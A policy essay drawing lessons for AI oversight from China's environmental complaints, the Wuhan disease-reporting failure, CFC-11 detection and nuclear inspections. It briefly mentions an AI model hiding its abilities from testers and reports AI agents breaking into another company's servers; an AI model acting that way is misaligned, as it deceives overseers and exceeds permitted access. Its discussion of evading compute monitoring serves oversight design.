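Censors can delete a post on a forbidden subject before many people see it. The complaint then loses the visibility that made public complaints work better than private ones. It becomes at best a private complaint, and there may be no office with a duty to answer it. The author may also get into trouble.

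Even posts on permitted subjects can come close to being censored. The censors whom King, Pan and Roberts studied removed posts that could bring people together to act, and the volunteers' posts seem to have worked because officials worried about such action. Those posts were polite requests, each about one plant, and they stayed up. If thousands of people in one city had shared a post about the same smelter, the city might have found it easier to have the post removed than to inspect the smelter.

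### The AI data that would have to be public

The volunteers could compare each plant's published reading with its legal limit, and a bureau had to respond to them. Among China's AI rules, the labelling rules come closest to these conditions, since anyone who recognises an unlabelled AI-generated video can tag the local cyberspace office.

For dangerous capabilities, the state would first have to make a test compulsory. It would then need to publish a register with an entry for every model on the market, showing:

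- the exact version tested, and the date of its release
- who tested it, when, and for which risks
- whether it passed
- any security incidents since release.

The questions and the model's dangerous answers could stay secret. If a model was on sale but its entry for biological weapons was blank, a student could notice and post a screenshot. The CAC's current lists don't allow this kind of complaint because they don't include results.

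A register would be weaker evidence than the emissions data, because its entries would come from the company or its tester. Citizens could spot a test that was missing, late or run on an older version, but they could not detect invented results.

The experiment probably understates what a private tip from an insider could do, because the environmental bureaus already knew about the violations, while the CAC might not know that a company had faked its results. Private reports can help when they contain new information. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes how NGOs helped clean up polluted waterways by sharing what they found with local governments.

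Public pressure would also be harder to build. A skipped safety test doesn't disturb people living nearby, so officials would have less unrest to fear until something went wrong. A complainant would probably have to tag the CAC or one of its local offices. Because the CAC also polices online content, it could order the removal of a post it disliked, whereas a city's environmental bureau had to ask someone else to remove a post on Weibo.

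Readers abroad could use the register too, by comparing its entries with the release dates of models they had downloaded.

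## The disease alert that was bypassed in Wuhan

A complaint on Weibo works because other people can see it, so censors can defeat it. A confidential report sent directly to the central government avoids that problem, provided local officials can't stop it on the way. China built such a reporting system for infectious diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, when local governments hid cases. In December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals did not use the system to report a new coronavirus.

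### How a report was meant to travel

Before SARS, each level of government reported disease figures to the next level up once a month. An online system replaced this procedure on 1 January 2004. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes how it works. A doctor who finds a dangerous infection tells the hospital's public health department, which enters the case. The system alerts the district's disease control centre and stores the record in a national database. Officials at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing can read the record without waiting for any mayor or provincial official to pass it on.

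A new disease is not on any list, so hospitals could also enter a case as pneumonia of unknown cause if the usual treatment failed. National standards gave them two hours to report an unknown infectious disease.

China's disease alert system looked impressive before the Wuhan outbreak. *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) cites official figures from 2013 that 98% of medical institutions at county level or above could report online, and that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours. In November 2019, China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished by the NZ Herald in 2020. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, had said in 2019 that there would never be another SARS incident.

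But the reporting system had gaps that had not mattered much until then. Doctors could not enter cases themselves, so a hospital could stop a report from being sent. China CDC ran the system but could not give orders to hospitals, or even to its own local branches. The law punished officials for concealing an epidemic, but there was no penalty for failing to use the online system, and the two-hour standard was not legally binding.

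A 2007 law put local governments in charge of all but the most serious health emergencies, including disease surveillance and the decision to warn the public. Lv and colleagues point out that local health officials depend on the leaders of their own city or province for their careers and must follow those leaders' orders, but they do not have to follow guidance from higher health authorities.

### The last days of December

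On 16 December Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient with a high fever that medicine did not bring down. By the end of the month, doctors across the city were calling their local disease control centres about similar patients, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market. The Chinese government credits Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in the city, with being the first to alert the authorities, on 27 December.

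Hospitals made these reports by phone, so nothing appeared in the national database. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission ordered every hospital to email it details of such cases by four that afternoon. By then the city's disease control offices had counted 25 cases.

Someone, possibly a worried medical worker, posted this order and a second one online the same day. At 17:43 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital, told a private chat group of former classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the market. About an hour later he added that the virus was a coronavirus, that its exact strain was still unknown, and that they should consider warning their families. China Heritage's *On the Third Anniversary of the Passing of Dr. Li Wenliang* gives the times and wording.

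The political scientist Dali Yang writes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that Gao Fu learned of the outbreak from social media that day. A team of experts reached Wuhan the next morning. National health officials say they then ordered the city to make its first public announcement, on 31 December. It described the cases as viral pneumonia with no clear sign of spread between people.

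Accounts differ on how the World Health Organization (WHO) learned about the outbreak. The *New York Times* wrote that the Chinese government informed the WHO's Beijing office on 31 December. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international inquiry, found in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) that the office noticed Wuhan's public bulletin and that headquarters learned from news reports. The Panel compiled a detailed chronology, so its account is probably more accurate.

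### Approval before reporting

Beijing now knew there was an outbreak, but it still depended on Wuhan for case numbers. The dates below come from Lv and colleagues, the Panel and the *New York Times*.

| January 2020 | In Wuhan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Hospitals enter the first cases in the online system | Chinese officials brief the WHO |
| 5 January | The city begins 13 days without reporting a new case | The WHO alerts all governments |
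| 6–17 January | The city, then the province, holds its annual political meetings | Thailand and Japan each confirm a case |
| 18 January | A model housing district holds its New Year banquet; the city reports 4 new cases | |
| 20 January | The city reports 136 new cases | National television confirms spread between people |
| 23 January | The lockdown begins | |

A hospital could enter a confirmed case only after the city's health commission and then the province's had approved it. On 3 January a district official told Ai's hospital that "we should report only after superiors had notified us". Staff there said that instructions to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all".

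The city also narrowed the definition of a case. From 3 January, it counted patients only if they had visited the market or had close contact with another patient who had been there. The Panel cites two later studies that could link only 55% to 66% of early confirmed cases to the market. Some of the other patients may have qualified through a contact, but the rule excluded those who would have shown most clearly that the virus was spreading between people.

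Lv and colleagues attribute the timing to local leaders' fear of unrest, especially around a major political event, and to the tourists who come for the New Year holiday. They see little sign that the city was acting on orders from above, since it also ignored advice from the National Health Commission.

### Was it only Wuhan's fault?

The Chinese government says the authorities released information openly and as early as possible. Its white paper, summarised in CGTN's *White Paper 'Fighting COVID-19'* (2020), refers to rules against withholding information or delaying reports. Other official statements and actions fit this account badly. According to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020), Feng Zijian, a deputy director of China CDC, said the direct system was "not activated that expeditiously". The leadership dismissed two health officials and later the Party secretaries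 of Hubei and Wuhan.

But blaming only the city suits Beijing. National officials learned of the outbreak about three days after the alert of 27 December, then took another three weeks to tell the public that the virus spread between people. Wuhan caused part of that delay by withholding information. On 30 December local investigators had recorded several infections in one family, which strongly suggested human spread, and Good Authority reports that China CDC's experts did not see their findings. But Dali Yang notes that several national laboratories were working on the virus by the first days of January. He thinks officials and experts put too much weight on the market and too little on the possibility of human spread.

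The Panel came to a similar view in its interim findings. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* quotes its judgement that "local and national health authorities" could have applied public health measures more forcefully. According to one estimate that the *New York Times* cited, aggressive action a week earlier in mid-January could have cut infections by two-thirds.

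### What happened to the doctors

Li's superiors investigated him, and on 3 January, the day the first cases entered the system, Wuhan police called him in, accused him of spreading false information and had him sign a letter acknowledging that his messages were "illegal". The Associated Press (2020) described him as one of several medical workers the authorities detained. According to the official inquiry, reported in China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate*, police neither detained nor fined him. The state had reason to prefer the milder version, but its investigators did criticise the police, and they found that one of the two officers who signed the letter had not been in the room.

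Li caught the virus at work and died on 7 February, aged 34. Amid public anger, China's top anti-corruption body opened its inquiry the same day. In March it found the reprimand inappropriate, and the police withdrew the letter, apologised to his family and punished two officers. The leadership also presented Li, a Party member, as one of the Party's own. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) interprets the announcement as a warning against treating him as an opposition figure.

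None of this could help a doctor deciding what to do in the first week of January. Ai later said she regretted not raising the alarm more loudly.

### Hotlines, rewards and a safe harbour

China has since revised its infectious disease law, effective September 2025, and adopted a Public Health Emergency Response Law, effective that November. Medical staff must report a suspected emergency online within two hours. Nobody may interfere with a report, and a person whose report proves to be a false alarm faces no liability. A hospital that conceals an emergency can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and, in serious cases, lose its licence. According to *April 2025*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2025), lower-level governments may now take the strictest control measures against an unknown disease without waiting for Beijing's permission.

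Provinces must also take tips from the public through the health hotline 12320, the general government hotline 12345, websites and WeChat accounts. Since February 2026, health workers who are first to report a major outbreak can earn up to 10,000 yuan each per outbreak and get preference for professional honours, according to a newsletter from Huashan Hospital (2026). The top reward for reporting major violations to market regulators is 100 times as much.

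The province decides who qualifies for the reward, but local authorities post the decision publicly and pay the money. Oddly, a doctor who embarrassed the city would therefore get a public reward from the city. The publicity suits a doctor who wants recognition, but the reward offers nothing to one who needs to stay anonymous.

The safe harbour also covers only reports to the authorities, not messages to friends. Under the emergency law, an individual who deliberately makes up or spreads false information about an emergency faces a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, and police penalties remain possible. Li's first message was wrong about SARS but honest, so a fair official would not punish him, but the officials who had to judge it in 2020 called it fake.

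Dali Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but doubts that any law can remove the career worries that discourage honesty in the first uncertain days. The reforms he finds most useful include new sources of information. Under rules from December 2025, the authorities also track fever-clinic visits, online drug sales and public discussion, none of which depends on one hospital's willingness to report.

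These channels do not cover AI. The emergency law deals with outbreaks, mass poisonings and similar health threats, so an AI incident would qualify only if it made people ill or threatened to. Market regulators did not design their larger rewards for AI models either, and the authorities may disclose an informant's identity when national security is at stake. An engineer could try calling 12345, but local governments run that hotline and may want the company's model approved.

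### Reporting an AI incident

Most alarms are false, so hospital directors are tempted to stay silent. Suppose one unusual cluster of illness in twenty turns out to be serious, and a director who hides a serious one faces a penalty of 50. The expected penalty for silence is then 2.5. If reporting always annoys local leaders, and this does the director a harm of 5, the director keeps quiet. The government could change the director's mind by raising the penalty above 100 or by reducing the harm from reporting to 2.

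Heavier penalties would work less well for AI companies, because a hidden incident may never come to light. If only half of serious incidents did, the penalty in this example would have to exceed 200. Making it safe to report works whether or not anyone would find out later.

China's incident rules require some security failures to be reported within a few hours, but the deadline does little if someone else decides what counts as an incident. An engineer should be able to report to the central regulator without approval from management or the local cyberspace office. The form should also have a category for unexplained behaviour, such as a model hiding its abilities from its testers, just as the disease system had one for pneumonia of unknown cause. Companies should not be able to narrow that category.

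The regulator also needs to be suspicious when no problems are reported. Wuhan officials reported no new cases for 13 days while doctors and visiting experts suspected that the disease was spreading. If a developer ran hundreds of tests and reported nothing odd for a year, while its rivals regularly reported a few problems, the regulator should inspect it.

Beijing learned of the outbreak in 2019 through informal warnings, which would be harder to get from an AI company. Patients turned up in several hospitals, so many people had information they could leak, and travellers soon carried the virus to Thailand and Japan, where Chinese officials could not control the case count. A dangerous incident inside a company's test environment might be known to only a dozen colleagues, which would make a leak easy to trace, and evidence of it might never appear abroad.

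Engineers at different companies talk to each other, much as Li talked to his classmates. Some of what they say will be wrong, because early warnings rely on partial information. If the law protects only reports to the regulator, a cautious engineer will not risk warning a friend at another laboratory that may be about to run the same test.

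## How scientists abroad detected banned CFC-11 from eastern China

An illegal chemical plant is harder to hide from other countries than a dangerous AI model, because some of its gas escapes and the wind carries it abroad. In 2018 American scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, although the world had agreed to stop by 2010.

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out such chemicals, each government reports its country's production to a United Nations secretariat. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, but the reports would not have included output from a hidden plant that a government did not know about, or preferred not to know about.

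### A gas that was disappearing too slowly

The evidence came from air measurements that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) takes at remote sites around the world. Sunlight destroys a CFC-11 molecule after about 57 years on average, so without further emissions the amount in the air would fall by about 1.7% a year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that it fell by only 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012. Leaks from old foam and equipment were replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the fall slowed to 0.4% a year.

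The slower fall in CFC-11 could also have meant that the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas, but two other findings pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern hemisphere had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 were now also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which had not been the case before 2013.

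Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from 54,000 to 67,000. Margins in this section are one standard deviation, so the true value should lie within them about two times in three. Their more detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

Some researchers thought old foam was an unlikely source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions, because the share of the stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives old foam a larger role. It models how long buildings last and what happens to foam after demolition, and concludes that other researchers overestimated unreported production. But even its highest estimate for old products, 56,000 tonnes a year, is 13,000 tonnes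 below the measured emissions for 2014 to 2018. The measurement has a margin of error of 10,000 tonnes, so the size of the illegal production is much less certain than its existence.

### From a reading to a region

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which part of the continent the CFC-11 came from. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are much closer, and their readings jump when the wind brings polluted air.

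Researchers use weather records to calculate where the air at a station has been over the previous days, and how much each region's emissions would have added to the reading. Suppose only regions A and B emit the gas. On Monday, each 1,000 tonnes of annual emissions from A would raise the reading by 2 units, and each 1,000 tonnes from B by 1 unit. On Tuesday, after the wind changes, the same emissions from A would raise it by 1 unit and from B by 3 units. If the station reads 25 units above normal on both days, A must emit 10,000 tonnes a year and B 5,000. The real calculation uses thousands of readings and divides the map into many squares. Errors in the wind data cause errors in the estimates, so researchers compare several models.

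Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2019 that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, as the scientists explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. It accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The scientists could not locate the rest, because the stations receive little air from western China and many other parts of the world.

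Measurements inside Shandong, some of them from Mount Tai, support the finding. *Constraining emission estimates of CFC-11 in eastern China* estimates the region's emissions at 14,700 tonnes a year, plus or minus 4,300, in 2014 and 2017–2018, though this may be an upper limit.

None of these measurements could identify a factory. They also recorded only the gas that had escaped, and most of the CFC-11 in insulating foam stays there for years. One company, Minghe in Zhejiang province, bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than two years. According to the case summary on InforMEA, only about 3 tonnes escaped during the company's production. Most of the rest left the premises in the insulation materials it sold, so a monitor at the factory gate might have recorded very little.

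### Asking the factories

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in Britain and the United States, identified 25 foam businesses through online searches and reached 21, according to UPI (2018). Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra said they were "quite blasé" about it. Traders told the group that most of the industry used the gas because it was cheaper and made better foam.

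Some of these claims need caution because companies that are easy to find online may not be typical, and a trader has an interest in telling a possible customer that everyone uses CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) calculated that the use these companies described could explain most of the global rise, but Chinese officials said they could not confirm the calculation. The companies' own admissions are stronger evidence, and independent laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA investigated.

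*The New York Times* was investigating at the same time as EIA, and neither needed Beijing's approval to publish. By 25 June 2018, the two had pointed to eight factories, according to a statement from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018).

### What Chinese inspectors found

The Chinese authorities had known that some companies broke the ban. According to China Daily, they uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes from 2010 to mid-2018. They did far more after the reports from abroad. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces China's own account, describes two hidden plants that the authorities demolished in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and the other in an idle factory in Henan.

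That autumn, officials inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11, an average of about 233,000 yuan each. The inspectors caught 1.5% of the companies whose products they tested, while 18 of the 21 companies that EIA reached had admitted using the gas. The two samples differ, which may explain some of the gap, but companies also had weeks of warning before the campaign. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reported EIA's finding that some companies kept a stock of legal chemicals "just for show".

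Officials took the low number as good news. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that a centre under the environment ministry responded to Rigby's study in May 2019 by saying the campaign showed that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible". That same month, the authorities destroyed another hidden plant in Henan, with 13 tonnes of CFC-11 on site. Minghe was also still buying the gas, as it had throughout the 2018 campaign.

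In June 2019 the ministry turned to monitoring producers of carbon tetrachloride, which is needed to make CFC-11. Only 16 companies in China produced it, as a by-product, so watching them was much easier than searching thousands of foam workshops. The ministry sent supervisors to all 16 in two-week shifts and ordered the companies to install meters that track their output. Ten chemical companies also set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production, sale or use.

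The first prison sentence came in 2020, when a court in Zhejiang gave Minghe's legal representative ten months. The fines came to 750,000 yuan, and the company forfeited more than 1.4 million in profits, according to China Daily. In purely financial terms, the company would have gained from cheating unless the chance of being caught was above about 65%. The prison term probably frightened other owners more than the financial penalties did.

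### Emissions fall again

CFC-11 emissions dropped sharply in 2019. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues estimated the global total from two independent measurement networks (*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, 2021), and other researchers estimated eastern China's share from the stations in South Korea and Japan. The table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Area | 2008–2012 | After the rise | 2019 |
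|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The wide margins of error on global emissions come partly from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. That uncertainty shifts the estimates for every period in the same direction, so the fall in emissions from 2018 to 2019 is known more precisely, at 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000. Eastern China accounts for roughly 60% of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points.

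Scientists have continued to find problems with related chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (2024) estimated that the region still emitted 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. These emissions may come from other industries and do not prove that anyone is making CFC-11 again. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) used the Gosan station to track HFC-23, another gas that the treaty now covers. HFC-23 emissions from eastern China fell by 30% between 2018 and 2023, but global emissions remained higher than countries' commitments implied.

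### Which part did the work?

The Chinese state closed the plants, which nobody else could have done. Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall in emissions mainly to enforcement in China and elsewhere. The official seizures alone don't explain the fall, because the CFC-11 found at the hidden plants in 2018 and 2019 came to about 43 tonnes, little more than two days of eastern China's extra emissions. The campaign must have worked mostly by scaring other producers or cutting off their raw material.

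Some of the decline may also have started before the scandal. Carbon tetrachloride emissions in eastern China fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already shrinking in 2017 or 2018. A possible cause is the first round of central environmental inspections, during which some local governments shut whole groups of workshops.

Even so, outside measurement probably mattered most. The environment minister, Li Ganjie, said the special enforcement campaigns followed the 2018 study, according to the Chinese government's *Environmental authority promises stronger fight against ozone depletion*. The strictest measures came a month after the second study, when the ministry had just declared the problem nearly non-existent. Measurement also showed whether the crackdown had worked, which counting inspections could not have done.

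Scientists had identified an unexplained source of CFC-11. Within two months, EIA linked it to an industry, a motive and named companies, which made the finding much harder to dismiss.

The pressure worked because the government wanted to be seen complying. China invited EIA itself to its 2019 ozone event, along with foreign media, and let some guests watch the new meters in operation. Compliance also cost little, since the offenders were small workshops that could switch to legal chemicals, and no national champion depended on them. Beijing would have had more to lose if the gas had come from its leading chemical company.

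The first paper did not appear until about five years after emissions began to rise. Because CFC-11 damages the ozone layer over decades, that was soon enough to avoid most of the harm.

### What AI leaves for outsiders to find

CFC-11 was unusually easy to police from abroad because it has no natural source, it lasts for decades in the atmosphere, and the legal amount of new production was practically zero. Heat is a less useful sign of AI training, because every other use of the same computers also gives off heat.

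Large AI data centres are nevertheless hard to hide. In its *Frontier Data Centers* database (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images and public documents such as building permits. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove, so analysts can work out how much power a building can use by counting the cooling units on the roofs and in the yards. Repeated images show when construction starts and when new halls are ready. Outsiders would find fewer public documents for a site in China and have to rely more on the images.

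A site's power draw gives a rough idea of its computing capacity. A 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 chips if each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needed 1.4 kilowatts, as was typical of Nvidia's H100. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second at full speed and averaged a third of that, the site would need about seven weeks for 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A site drawing ten times the power would need about five days.

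The calculation shows only what the site could do. During those seven weeks the chips might have trained a new model, answered questions for millions of users or produced video. Detailed electricity data might help distinguish these uses, because chips training one model tend to work and pause together, making the site's power use swing. But the grid company and the operator hold that data, and an operator can smooth the swings with batteries. Even a clear sign of training would not show what was in the training data, or whether the company tested whether the finished model could help with biological weapons.

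Companies can also avoid notice by splitting the work among several ordinary-looking data centres. Someone who further trains an open-weight model for a harmful purpose may need only a few dozen chips, which would fit in an office.

Undercover work like EIA's can uncover some things that images can't show. Corvino learned how Chinese filing vendors operate by posing as a customer, much as EIA found foam makers willing to talk. But a company that skips a safety test isn't selling anything that would give it a reason to tell a stranger.

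AI incidents sometimes cross borders, as a gas does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, they left traces on another company's machines, where OpenAI could not delete them at will. Such evidence appears only after something has gone wrong. Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared site much earlier, but foreign governments would still need someone inside the building to find out what the chips were doing.

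## Weapons inspectors in closed states

Foreign inspectors can enter buildings that satellites can only photograph from above, if the government lets them in. Most governments do so for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks that states use nuclear material only as they have promised. By 30 June 2025, it had inspection agreements, called safeguards agreements, in force with 191 states. Most are based on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

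### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits a warehouse. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If inspectors weigh the stock and find 590 kg, the plant's operator has to explain the missing 10 kg.

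Measurement errors limit this method. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an uncertainty of 1% would amount to 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

Nuclear inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They compare each plant with its declared design while the state builds, runs and dismantles it. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work.

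None of this helps if the inspectors are in the wrong building. Under an ordinary agreement, routine inspections cover only the points in a plant through which material is expected to flow. The agency can demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, found that it had not used that right in some 50 years, with two minor exceptions in Romania and North Korea. Kelley, a former inspector, explains that such a demand could cause a major crisis with a sovereign state. The agency prefers to arrange informal "transparency visits".

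After failures in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. According to the IAEA, inspectors can then usually enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there. By contrast, Beijing's environmental teams gave provinces up to six weeks' notice. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 of the 191 states had it in force in mid-2025.

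### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited three sites at the Tuwaitha research centre, all within 100 metres of one another. The centre had 80 more buildings, which the inspectors never asked to enter, according to Kay (1993), who led three of the inspections after the Gulf War. Iraq did much of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha in undeclared buildings.

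After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, later the scientific head of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, whether staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would hinder the work. By his own account, Jaffar immediately said no. According to Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, the programme grew to an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and came within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

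According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to make bomb metal from uranium that inspectors had already counted. It would wait for the routine inspection of November 1990, then convert its highly enriched reactor fuel by April 1991. Inspections were six months apart, so the next one would have come at about the time the work was done.

American intelligence knew more than the IAEA but also missed a great deal. Analysts dismissed Tarmiya, a huge enrichment site, because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply in satellite pictures. Iraq had brought in 150 megawatts through 25 km of underground cable and relied on a much wider military exclusion zone instead of a fence. Kay said the Iraqis had learned how to deceive satellites partly from American intelligence that Washington shared during their war with Iran.

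Iraq's defeat in war exposed its nuclear programme. The United Nations forced Iraq to let inspectors visit any site and interview anyone, far more than a normal safeguards agreement allows. An engineer who fled after the war then revealed that Iraq had built calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets. American analysts had thought calutrons too slow for anyone to use, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

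In June 1991, satellite images showed Iraqis moving the machines' giant discs to another army camp. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Washington alerted Kay's team, which forced its way in and photographed the discs while guards fired shots over a UN vehicle. That September, a tip from another defector led inspectors to the room in Baghdad where Iraq kept its nuclear documents. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for days.

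The engineer had staged his own death on a highway to protect his relatives. Publishing his story helped inform the world but led to their deaths. According to Kay, a journalist printed it within two months, and the regime killed the engineer's family down to second cousins.

The inspectors' own habits could also mislead them. At al-Atheer, where Iraq worked on the bomb itself, an American inspector told Kay that the site could not be a weapons plant because it did not meet US workplace safety standards.

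Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, reports that the IAEA, whose Iraq office he led, had almost finished destroying, removing or disabling Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by early 1994. Iraq still denied that al-Atheer was a weapons site until the summer of 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left the country. Expecting him to talk, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents, four years after inspectors had gained almost unlimited rights.

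Defectors' stories later did harm. Inspectors were out of Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002, and Baute recalls that anyone could embellish or invent a claim because nobody there could check it. After inspectors returned, the IAEA carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search afterwards did not contradict the agency's finding. Informants had been good at telling inspectors where to look, but inspections were still needed to show whether the informants were right.

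### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared that it had extracted plutonium from used fuel once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams.

Chemists can estimate when someone extracted a batch of plutonium by measuring the americium in it. Extraction removes americium, and more then builds up as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of the plutonium-241 turns to americium in the first year and about 13% within three years. If samples said to come from one batch have different ages, the operator must have extracted plutonium more than once.

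The IAEA's laboratories concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, later reported a defector's claim that the true amount was 12 kg.

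Waste stores might have settled the question, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like them. The North Koreans had tried to disguise these by planting trees, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. North Korea let officials see the visible floor of one building but refused to let them return to take samples and examine the basement, which they had not entered. It objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party.

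| Date | The IAEA and the UN Security Council | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| February 1993 | The IAEA demands a special inspection, and its board backs the demand | Refuses |
| March 1993 | | Gives notice that it will leave the NPT |
| April–May 1993 | The IAEA reports a breach; the Council "invites" North Korea to comply | |
| June 1993 | | Suspends its withdrawal and accepts inspections of declared sites only |
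| May 1994 | | Unloads its reactor fuel in a way that destroys the evidence |
| June 1994 | The IAEA suspends technical aid | Leaves the IAEA |

In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors worth about $4 billion. The agreement postponed access to the waste stores for at least five to seven years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

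The laboratories had reached their finding by the summer of 1992, 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. That finding led to a freeze that kept inspectors at the plutonium plants for eight years, but North Korea never fully accounted for its plutonium.

### The Soviet programme under a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then greatly expanded their weapons programme. Much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

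In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and independent investigators could not go and check. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line.

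The wider programme became known abroad through people who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work to turn plague into a weapon. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders privately, so the public learned little at the time. When the two governments sent experts to four sites in January 1991, their Soviet hosts concealed equipment and gave false explanations.

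President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. That year Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, moved to the United States and described its scale. Russia also agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits soon ended and never included Russia's main military biological laboratories.

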